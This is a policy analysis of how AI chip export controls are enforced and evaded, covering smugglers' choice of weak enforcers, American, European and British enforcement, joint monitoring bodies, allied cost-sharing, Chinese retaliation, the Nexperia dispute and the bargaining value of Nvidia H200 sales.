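### Why smugglers choose the weakest enforcer

Suppose a trader can make $20 million by smuggling a batch of chips, and the penalty is $100 million. The expected penalty exceeds the profit only if the chance of getting caught is above 20%.

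The table shows three countries with the same rule and the same penalty, but different chances of catching the trader.

| Country | Chance of getting caught | Expected penalty | Profit minus expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | $30 million | −$10 million |
| B | 20% | $20 million | 0 |
| C | 2% | $2 million | $18 million |

The trader ships through country C, and would still do so if country A doubled its chance of catching smugglers to 60%. If smugglers spread their deals evenly across the three countries, their average chance of getting caught would be 17%. Once they all move to C, it falls to 2%, even though no agency has become worse at its job.

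A bigger fine won't fix this. At a 2% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion, and a small trading company would go bankrupt long before paying that much. Country C has to catch more than one smuggler in five, so an extra inspector is worth far more there than in Country A.

This calculation assumes that traders know the odds and care only about money. A person who might go to prison may give up at much lower odds.

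### From a tip to a conviction

To deter violations, enforcement has to penalise those it catches, so every step of a case has to succeed. If a case has four steps and each succeeds two times in three, just under 20% of cases end in a penalty, which is slightly too few to deter the trader above.

A Malaysian company could buy 500 AI servers, tell the American seller that they are for its own data centre, and then send them to Shenzhen through Hong Kong.

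Officials could look for diverted AI servers by comparing Taiwan's server exports to Malaysia with the capacity of Malaysian data centres. A large gap would suggest diversion, but trade statistics don't name companies and often count AI servers together with ordinary ones. Customs declarations do name companies, but they are confidential, so one country's customs agency usually needs a legal agreement before it can share them with another's.

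Agencies therefore depend heavily on tips. Britain's Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation (OTSI) received 178 reports of possible breaches in the year to March 2026. OTSI (2026) says 62% came from sectors with a legal duty to report, mainly finance. It opened only about 6% of its cases on its own initiative. A country without such a duty would probably hear about far fewer breaches.

**Checking the site.** In an end-use check, officials visit the buyer and compare the serial numbers on its servers with the sales records. American officials can't enter a Malaysian building without permission, so they need the Malaysian government's help. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has only 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad to cover every kind of controlled good. In the Megaspeed case, American agents visited the company with Singaporean officials in June 2025, at least five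 months after opening their investigation, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026).

Under a policy from October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check on a buyer for 60 days, BIS can start adding the buyer to a public list of companies it couldn't verify. After another 60 days, it can start moving the buyer to the Entity List. This puts pressure on a buyer that wants more American goods, but the buyer could move 500 servers within those 120 days.

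**Asking another government for evidence.** If the servers are missing, investigators need the company's bank records and emails. They usually request these under a mutual legal assistance treaty, through which governments collect evidence for each other's courts. An answer can take many months. Bank secrecy and privacy laws may limit what the other government can hand over. Chinese law forbids people in China to give evidence to foreign prosecutors without official approval, and Hong Kong suspended its legal assistance agreement with the United States in 2020.

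Many governments also refuse to help unless the conduct would be a crime in their own country. This requirement should be easier to meet in Malaysia, which now has its own permit rule, than in Singapore, where prosecutors would have to prove fraud.

**Prosecuting.** American prosecutors have to prove that the defendant broke the law knowingly and get the defendant into an American court. Extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving intent, but collecting the money from a foreign shell company can be hard. The two departments say that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

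### The American, European and British systems

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | BIS, with the Justice Department for crimes | Each member state | OTSI for services and conduct abroad, and the customs authority HMRC for exports and crimes |
| Staff | 299 enforcement positions at BIS | No common agency | About 40 people at OTSI |
| Maximum civil penalty | Twice the deal's value or about $374,000, whichever is higher | Varies by member | Half the breach's value or £1 million, whichever is higher |
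| Maximum prison term | 20 years | At least five years for the most serious sanctions offences | 10 years |
| Recent penalties | $324 million in 2025 | No single total | None from OTSI; about £2.5 million in HMRC settlements since 2022 |

If the trader's $20 million profit came from a $50 million sale, the maximum fine would be $100 million under American law and $25 million under British law. At those maximums, a 20% chance of getting caught would be enough to cancel the profit under American law, but the chance would have to be 80% under British law.

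**The United States** has the largest agency of the three and has recently imposed much larger penalties. Kessler (2026), who runs BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Three recent cases involved chips or the tools for making them:

- Cadence Design Systems agreed in July 2025 to pay BIS $95 million for exporting chip design software to parties on the Entity List.
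- Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over chipmaking equipment that went to SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker, through a South Korean subsidiary.
- Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over microelectronics and car software that reached a company on the Entity List.

The Applied Materials case involved 56 shipments worth about $126 million, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The $252 million penalty was the legal maximum. Assuming a profit of 40 cents on each dollar of sales, it would have deterred the company only if the company saw more than a 20% chance of getting caught. Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million BIS penalty* reports that, according to BIS, the company's staff had discussed the risk of losing SMIC's business if they waited for licence decisions. The settlement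 also includes a three-year export ban, which BIS suspended but can activate if the company breaks certain terms. The ban is a much bigger threat than the fine because the company sells most of its machines abroad.

BIS's head of enforcement, Peters (2026), told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the maximum penalties are too low to deter violations. A bill would raise the limit to four times the deal's value (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control*, 2025). The trader with the $50 million sale would then face a $200 million fine, and a 10% chance of getting caught would be enough to deter them. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that Congress was still considering higher fines in September and that the government was doing less to train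 companies in the rules.

Record penalties don't show that BIS is catching a larger share of violators, because much of the money comes from a few big cases. The three companies in those cases are easy to punish, since they have assets and want to keep trading. Peters notes that in the 2025 fiscal year BIS's enforcement arm cost $87 million and generated $192 million in penalties and another $81 million in criminal forfeitures. These figures are a reasonable argument for hiring more investigators, but an agency that judges itself by money collected may neglect the shell companies that smuggle AI chips.

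The number of investigators is a better guide to the chance of getting caught. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that BIS as a whole grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, while taking on the chip controls and the sanctions on Russia. For the 2027 fiscal year, Kessler asked Congress to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million, its positions from 299 to 669 and its officials abroad from 25 to 65. New staff would need training, so even full funding might not have much effect on cases until 2028.

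The EU adopts sanctions jointly, but its member states enforce them. A 2024 directive requires them to treat serious violations as crimes. For the worst offences, each country's maximum prison term must be at least five years, and its maximum fine for companies must be at least 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million. If the goods are military or dual-use, a violation can be a crime even when it results from serious negligence rather than intent (National Law Review, *Lost in Transposition*, 2025). Countries can exempt conduct involving less than €10,000.

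EU member states had until 20 May 2025 to put the sanctions criminalisation directive into national law. Two months later, the European Commission opened proceedings against 18 of them for failing to do so. By June 2026, it had closed the cases against Germany, Cyprus, Portugal, Romania and Croatia, according to *EU member state transposition of the EU sanctions criminalisation directive* (O'Kane, 2026). O'Kane counts nine cases as still open. Four of those countries, Italy, Czechia, Hungary and Malta, had passed laws since the proceedings began, and the other five had not. These figures don't account for all of the original 18 cases.

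The directive would do little about chip technology going to China, because it covers sanctions and not export controls in general. It would apply if a company sent a chipmaking machine from Rotterdam to Russia in breach of EU sanctions. Sending the same machine to China without a licence would normally break the EU's dual-use regulation instead, and each member state sets its own penalties for that.

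National rules on dual-use goods differ too. Wikborg Rein's *Export controls alert* (2026) reports that 16 members have extended their transit controls to goods not on the common list. A smuggler could route unlisted parts through one of the other 11.

The United Kingdom created the Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation (OTSI) in October 2024 to enforce trade sanctions through civil penalties. It hasn't imposed any yet, partly because it can't investigate breaches from before it opened. It says many of its investigations are at an advanced stage. Of the 104 cases it closed in its last reporting year, it found no breach in 41 and passed 40 to HM Revenue and Customs.

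HMRC has opened 101 investigations into trade sanctions breaches since 2022, 22 of them criminal, and has referred only two for prosecution, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister of State for Trade* (2026). Companies had reported 83 of the 101 themselves, and many of those were probably honest mistakes, so the low number of referrals doesn't prove that HMRC is lenient. But the figures do suggest that smugglers who don't report themselves face little risk of prosecution.

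Since spring 2026, OTSI has also been able to stop a suspicious export before it leaves by sending the exporter a notice, after which shipping the goods without a licence is a crime. Previously, officials could only warn the exporter, who could ignore them. The power covers goods that might reach any of ten sanctioned destinations, including Russia and Iran, but not China. British officials who thought that unlisted parts were going to a Chinese chip factory through Malaysia would need a different power.

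### What joint bodies can do

The G7 set up an Enforcement Coordination Mechanism in 2023 for its sanctions on Russia. Officials use it to compare evasion routes and agree on what to tell companies and transit countries. In September 2024 they published their first joint guidance for exporters. The EU, the United States, Japan and Britain also meet about four times a year as the Trade Sanctions Quad, which Britain's Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation (OTSI) helps to chair.

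These groups can keep four or seven governments from unintentionally working against each other. If Japanese officials discover that a trader in Dubai is buying parts for Russia, they can warn the others before the trader places its next order in Germany. But neither group can open an investigation or make a member prosecute, and neither includes the countries through which most of the diverted goods pass.

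The **Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team** (MSMT), which took over from the UN's North Korea panel after Russia's veto in 2024, does more of its work in public. Eleven governments set it up that October: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Unlike the UN panel, it has no Russian or Chinese expert, and no outside government can veto its reports.

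For *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) combined information from its members' governments with public sources. It estimated that North Korea had between 35,600 and 101,280 workers in at least 17 countries, and that they earned the country $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Before publishing, the team notified 35 governments so that they could investigate or reply, and it included their substantive answers in the report.

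Some governments act on this kind of information. After an October 2025 report on North Korean IT workers, Argentina froze assets and opened an investigation into a suspected money launderer, and Pakistan brought a case against an alleged forger (Greig, 2026, *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*). Vietnam and Laos also took steps. These countries had no strong reason to protect the people involved, and the MSMT had given them leads they might never have found themselves. A joint body could raise the odds of getting caught in a country like C in the same way.

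The MSMT has had much less effect on governments that want the trade to continue. Nearly all the workers are in China and Russia, and about 10,000 new ones arrived in China between January 2025 and January 2026. The estimate for China ranges from 20,000 to 70,000, which shows how little the team can see there. The 11 governments still want the Security Council to bring back the UN panel, according to their statement in Mr. Sanctions' *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026). The MSMT can't impose penalties, but its members can. In October they welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions on North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

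### A monitoring team for AI chips

A chip team could borrow the MSMT's methods, but it would start without a common rule. The MSMT judges countries against UN resolutions that bind every member state and that Russia and China voted for. No UN resolution bans the sale of AI chips to China. The governments in a chip team would first have to outlaw the same conduct in each country, such as lying about who will receive a chip or re-exporting it without a permit. Differences in what each country treats as an offence would then no longer hinder their requests to each other for evidence.

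It would also need different members. The MSMT includes the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which all matter for chips, but not Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, or Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, where many of them go. Taiwan would probably have to join through its export control agency, because most governments don't recognise it as a state.

The team's most useful tool would be a shared register of serial numbers. Chipmakers would enter each advanced chip when they sold it, and data centres would confirm its arrival. If a chip registered in Johor turned up in a smuggling case in Hong Kong, investigators would know within minutes who had bought it. Chipmakers would object to showing their customer lists to foreign governments, so the register could let a member look up a suspect chip without browsing everyone's orders. Members would also need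 laws that let their agencies share case files. Britain has made a start, since OTSI already has the power to give information to its foreign counterparts.

Inspectors would be the main running cost. Suppose 400 data centres in the transit countries hold enough advanced chips to be worth inspecting, and a pair of inspectors can check one site a week. Visiting each site twice a year would take 800 visits, or 16 pairs working 50 weeks. Those 32 inspectors would outnumber the enforcement officials BIS now has abroad, but their salaries would cost less than a few hundred AI servers. The team should notify governments in advance, as the MSMT does, but not the data centres, since a warning would give a smuggler time to borrow servers for the day.

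The members would also have to agree on what happens when a government ignores a notification. They could give the government 30 days to open an investigation and, if it didn't, stop licensing new chips to the company in question until it did. The hardest part would be persuading Singapore and Malaysia to join. Both would be letting foreign inspectors into one of their fastest-growing industries to enforce restrictions on China that they didn't choose.

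## Sharing the costs and deciding what to trade away

Companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have already given up Chinese customers because of controls that Washington designed. Singapore and Malaysia would face costs too if they joined, and China can retaliate against any country that does. A coalition has to decide who bears these costs, and whether to keep the controls or trade some of them for Chinese limits on AI.

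### Who loses sales

Lost sales are hard to measure because nobody knows what Chinese buyers would have ordered without the controls. The table shows what one large company in each country had at stake.

| Company | Sales at stake | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ASML (Netherlands) | China provided more than a third of its 2024 revenue of about €28 billion | Chinese sales rose from about €3 billion in 2022 to €10 billion in 2024, but ASML expects China's share to fall to about 20% this year |
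| Tokyo Electron (Japan) | China provided about 40% of its sales in the year to March 2025 | China's share rose after Japan's 2023 controls |
| Samsung (South Korea) | Memory for Chinese AI chips, which the US restricted in December 2024 | Operating profit fell by more than half in the second quarter of 2025, and Samsung partly blamed American restrictions |
| TSMC (Taiwan) | Huawei provided 14% of its revenue in 2019 | TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, but its total revenue still rose by 25% that year |

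At first, ASML and Tokyo Electron sold more to China because factories there stockpiled machines and bought older types that the controls didn't cover. Most of their losses may still be ahead. If the restrictions that JP Morgan expects cut ASML's revenue by 10%, it would lose about €2.8 billion a year, even at 2024 revenue levels.

*Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset these uneven costs if it wants allied controls to last. It can't slow China much without the cooperation of the allies that supply memory chips and machines. When Japan agreed to restrict chipmaking tools in 2023, some Japanese politicians and business leaders feared that Beijing would retaliate and that companies that depend on Chinese customers would suffer. Park adds that the Trump administration's disagreements over which chips Nvidia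 may sell to China make this diplomacy harder.

Offsetting the costs is probably cheaper now than it will be later. TSMC quickly replaced Huawei as a customer because other companies wanted its factory capacity, and the AI boom is creating similar demand today. A toolmaker with a full order book can sell a machine to another buyer, but in a slump it might go unsold.

### Four ways to offset the costs

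**Compensation** is the most direct option. It should cover lost profit rather than lost sales. A company that loses €3 billion of sales at a 30% margin is €900 million worse off, because it also avoids the cost of building the machines. The money could come from the 25% tariff that the United States charges on Nvidia's H200 chips when they pass through the country on their way to China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, so the tariff could have raised up to about $600 million. But American politicians would have to defend paying a profitable Dutch company, and companies would have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

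Market access, such as lower American tariffs, may be easier to get through Congress, but it usually helps companies other than the ones the controls hurt. A lower tariff on cars would please Toyota and the Japanese government but do nothing for Tokyo Electron, which would keep lobbying against the controls.

Under **assured chip supply**, the United States would promise allies a place in the queue for advanced chips. Current American policy protects American buyers this way, but not Japanese or Dutch ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters seeking to sell H200s to China to certify that the sale won't delay any order for use in the United States. Extending the certificate to cover allied customers' orders would cost the American government almost nothing.

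**Exemptions** are tempting because they cost no public money, but they can ruin an export control. Suppose four countries each make a quarter of the 100 etching machines that Chinese factories want every year. If one country gets an exemption, China can buy 25 machines a year at first. But that country's companies will expand, and once they can build 80 a year for China, the other three countries will have given up all their sales to cut China's supply by 20%. They will soon ask for exemptions too. An exemption does less harm if the buyer still lacks something else, since extra etching machines are of little use to a factory that is short of lithography machines.

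The United States weakens its own case when it exempts American companies. American-owned data centres in Malaysia can get chips without the new country licence that their local competitors need. Tan (2026) makes a similar complaint in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*. The Netherlands has kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China at considerable cost, but an American company then got permission to sell China the H200, a chip that TSMC makes with those machines.

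### How China retaliates

China's strongest means of economic pressure is its licensing of rare earths. In October 2025 it announced that certain foreign-made goods, including magnets, would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The usual American threshold for goods going to China is 25%. China suspended the rule as part of its truce with Washington, which now runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

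The older rare earth licences remain, and Chinese officials can cause trouble by processing them slowly. After the May 2026 summit, American officials said China was keeping its promises on rare earths, but Mariani reports that American buyers were still complaining about delays. A delay is harder to respond to than a ban because China can say it is still considering the application.

China can also punish individual foreign companies and organisations by adding them to its Unreliable Entity List, which lets it restrict their trade and investment in China. It added 76 in 2025, up from three in 2024. It issued further regulations on supply chains in April 2026.

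Other Chinese rules penalise compliance with foreign sanctions. A 2021 blocking rule lets the Commerce Ministry order companies not to obey a foreign measure. Mariani notes that the ministry has used it to tell Chinese refiners to ignore American sanctions on Iranian oil. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021, lets Chinese companies sue those that carry out foreign restrictions against them.

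Mariani expects the EU to become less willing to copy American controls that appear to be part of a US-China dispute, especially if doing so exposes Europe to retaliation. The Nexperia case gave European governments good reason to be reluctant.

### Nexperia

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes cheap, basic chips for car headlights, airbags and brakes. Its owner, Wingtech, is a Chinese company that the United States put on the Entity List in December 2024. At the end of September 2025, the affiliates rule extended the same restrictions to Nexperia.

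At about the same time, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of Nexperia. A court in Amsterdam then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who was also Wingtech's founder, and put an administrator in charge of Wingtech's voting rights. The government denied responding to American pressure. But according to Tan, court documents record Dutch officials telling Nexperia that it might get an exemption from the Entity List if it removed Zhang.

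China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's chips, more than 70% of which go through China for assembly, testing or packaging. Volvo and Volkswagen warned that factories might close, and DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that some European production lines stalled for several weeks.

Trump and Xi then agreed a truce. The United States paused the affiliates rule, which had restricted Nexperia, about six weeks after introducing it, and China began allowing the chips to be exported on 1 November. The Dutch government suspended its own order later that month, but the Netherlands still had a broken company and an angry owner. European carmakers didn't find a way around the shortage until January 2026.

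The affiliates rule was not the only cause. According to Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, the court was concerned with what Nexperia and its business needed, and the minister's order played no part in its decision. Zhang's management might have led to a court case even without the American rule. The more serious failure was that the Netherlands' allies had no joint response ready when China cut off the chips.

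Tan suggests that the allies could have threatened in advance that, if China stopped Nexperia's exports, they would all restrict goods that China can't easily replace, such as precision machine tools and aircraft parts. The threat would be frightening, but it would work only if China believed that every ally would carry it out, including the United States, which was negotiating its own truce at the time. The EU has a law for retaliating against economic coercion but has never used it.

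Stockpiles would offer more modest protection. Nexperia's worldwide sales are about $2 billion a year, so three months' output would cost roughly $500 million. That is a small sum for the European car industry, and basic chips keep for years. Tan also proposes that allies invest together in packaging factories outside China, so that the first country to act doesn't bear the whole cost. Nexperia is already adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

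### When a company can't obey both sides

The Nexperia dispute now spans two legal systems. According to Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026), Wingtech has sued Nexperia and three of its Dutch executives in Guangdong under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, in a claim it provisionally valued at about €1 billion. Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026) reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others, alleging that they set up a rival supply chain in China.

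On 2 November 2026, a court in Dongguan issued an order that Wingtech could use to stop Nexperia from selling its assets or intellectual property. Nine days later, the Amsterdam court barred Wingtech from using it that way. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the Dutch court also told Wingtech to withdraw two claims in China within seven days. Wingtech replied that the Dutch ruling has no legal effect in China and warned that anyone who helps violate the Chinese order could be liable there (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

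Suppose Nexperia wants to sell a chip design to a manufacturer in India to replace the production it has lost in China. The Amsterdam court has forbidden Wingtech to obstruct this kind of deal, but the sale could violate the Dongguan order, and the Indian buyer might be liable too if it does business in China. Nexperia could satisfy both courts by dropping the deal, but then it couldn't rebuild its supply chain.

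Some people don't have that option. During the 2025 crisis, the Chinese government told Nexperia's staff in China to ignore orders from the Dutch headquarters, so anyone who received an order from headquarters had to disobey one or the other. A European toolmaker could face the same problem if its government refused it a licence to supply a Chinese factory. Shipping the machine would be a crime at home, and the factory might sue in China if the company didn't ship it.

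Companies in this position will tend to obey whichever side can hurt them more. Most of the Dutch court's orders carry fines of €5 million per day or per violation, capped at €100 million each and €300 million in total, so a daily fine would reach its cap after 20 days. Wingtech is fighting for control of a company with $2 billion in annual sales and may well decide that the fines are worth paying. Allied governments could make it cheaper for their own companies to obey by promising to cover any damages that Chinese courts award against those companies for following their home country's export law.

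### The H200 offer

American policy on Nvidia's H200 is the nearest thing to a test of whether the United States can bargain with chip controls. The H200 is a Hopper chip, a generation older than Blackwell. After meeting Xi in late 2025, Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers.

On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began judging each application. The chip's total processing performance must be below 21,000, a limit that allows the H200 but not the B200. An American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and total sales of a chip to China can't exceed half of its sales in the United States. The agency still presumes that it will refuse chips for Chinese companies' data centres outside China, so a Chinese company could get a licence for a data centre in Shanghai more easily than for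 one in Malaysia.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | More Chinese companies had American licences, but deliveries were negligible |
| August | ByteDance and Tencent received their first chips, though most of their allowance had to stay outside mainland China |
| August to October | Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China |
| Early November | About 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval |
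| 17 November | Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them |

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, didn't explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. The Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 chips each. Nvidia can easily bear the $2.4 billion loss, which was about 2% of its data-centre revenue that quarter.

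The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 H200s at $30,000 each. Either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sold, or the figure is too high. If the figure is right, the United States has already given up much of its leverage over those chips. Morrison Foerster notes that American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips have passed the main American checkpoint but not yet the Chinese one.

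Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The offer of H200s was therefore worth much less to China's government than to its companies, which were short of computing power. But it was a poor test of what China would concede for relief, because Washington asked for no limits on AI in return and the H200 was not Nvidia's best chip.

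### Do controls help or hinder an agreement?

Supporters of chip controls argue that they keep the United States ahead, which gives American companies time to be careful and American diplomats something to offer. Critics reply that the controls speed up the growth of China's own chip industry and undermine talks with China.

The American lead is much larger in computing power than in AI models. The United States has added about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China since 2022, but the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Those months still matter, because if METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a six-month lead is a threefold difference in the length of task a model can do.

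A lead makes AI safer only if someone uses it to slow down. Anthropic's six-week training delay used very little of that lead. So far, American companies have mostly used the time gained from the controls to go faster.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a reliable chokepoint, because smugglers evade the controls and companies such as DeepSeek have learned to get more out of fewer chips. It proposes adding compute thresholds, restrictions on who can run advanced models at scale, and checks on cloud customers. The point about smuggling is fair, but the efficiency argument is weaker because an American company can use the same methods on far more chips. Chatham House also accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

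The critics are probably right that export controls have helped Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers who would have preferred Nvidia. But China had plans to make its own chips well before the United States began restricting AI chips in 2022. Beijing also protected its chipmakers even when Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, which suggests that removing the controls now would not reverse the effect.

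The Chinese government was apparently willing to leave the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong in storage, although they would provide almost as much computing power as a year of Huawei's planned output. Huawei's reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies. If each has about 40% of an H100's speed, as in Huawei's 910C processor, together they would match 640,000 H100s. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 and has more memory. Leaving the H200s in storage shows how much China wants independence, but also how far its own production is from meeting demand.

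The controls haven't stopped the US and China from talking, or from reaching agreements that require little of either side. The two governments agreed on an incident channel while the controls were in force, and Trump and Xi met on the day the remote access rule took effect. It is harder to say whether the controls prevent an agreement on limits, because neither government has offered one.

Much of the dispute depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it comes in 2027 or 2028, Chinese chipmakers won't have time to catch up, and even leaky controls could decide who has the most computing power at that point. If it comes around 2050, China will probably have built its own supply chain long before then, and the United States will have used up its leverage and its allies' goodwill for a temporary lead. The controls also become less useful in bargaining every year that Chinese output grows,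 so a government that plans to trade them away should do so early.

### What an exchange would need

American negotiators kept chips out of the September 2026 talks, and Stanciuc's account doesn't explain why. One plausible explanation is that the Americans wanted only an incident channel, which Bessent presented as a means of communication rather than a treaty, so they had no need to offer concessions in return. If chips had been included, a dispute over export licences could also have delayed the channel, and members of Congress who want tighter controls would have been angry. But negotiators can't bargain for Chinese restraint if they aren't allowed to discuss what China most wants.

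If they were, they would have to choose relief that the United States could withdraw when China broke the deal.

| What China might get | Can the US take it back? | Effect on checking a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Not once they arrive | Inspectors would know the serial numbers, but China would have more compute |
| Rented computing power abroad | Yes, within hours | The chips stay where foreign inspectors can reach them |
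| Parts and servicing for chipmaking machines | Partly, as machines wear out | China could make more chips that appear in no foreign record |

Rented computing power looks like the best thing to offer China first, because China would lose access to the chips as soon as it refused an inspection, though it would keep any model it had already trained. But the United States restricted such rentals in November, and China's government may not value them much, since they would leave Chinese companies dependent on foreign data centres.

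Chips could still be part of a deal if the United States released them in stages. Suppose it sent 50,000 H200s each quarter, but only if inspectors had visited the data centres on China's register. If the deal collapsed after three quarters, China would keep 150,000 chips instead of 600,000. But even the first 50,000 could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, enough for a very large training run, so they would need to go to declared sites that inspectors already monitored.

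The allies would also need a say. If Washington let China buy American chips while Dutch and Japanese companies still couldn't sell it their chipmaking machines, American companies would gain revenue from a concession that the allies' lost sales had helped make possible. The coalition could agree beforehand on which controls to relax first and how to divide the new sales. Congress would also have to leave the president enough discretion to keep the deal, and China would need some assurance that the next president would keep it too.
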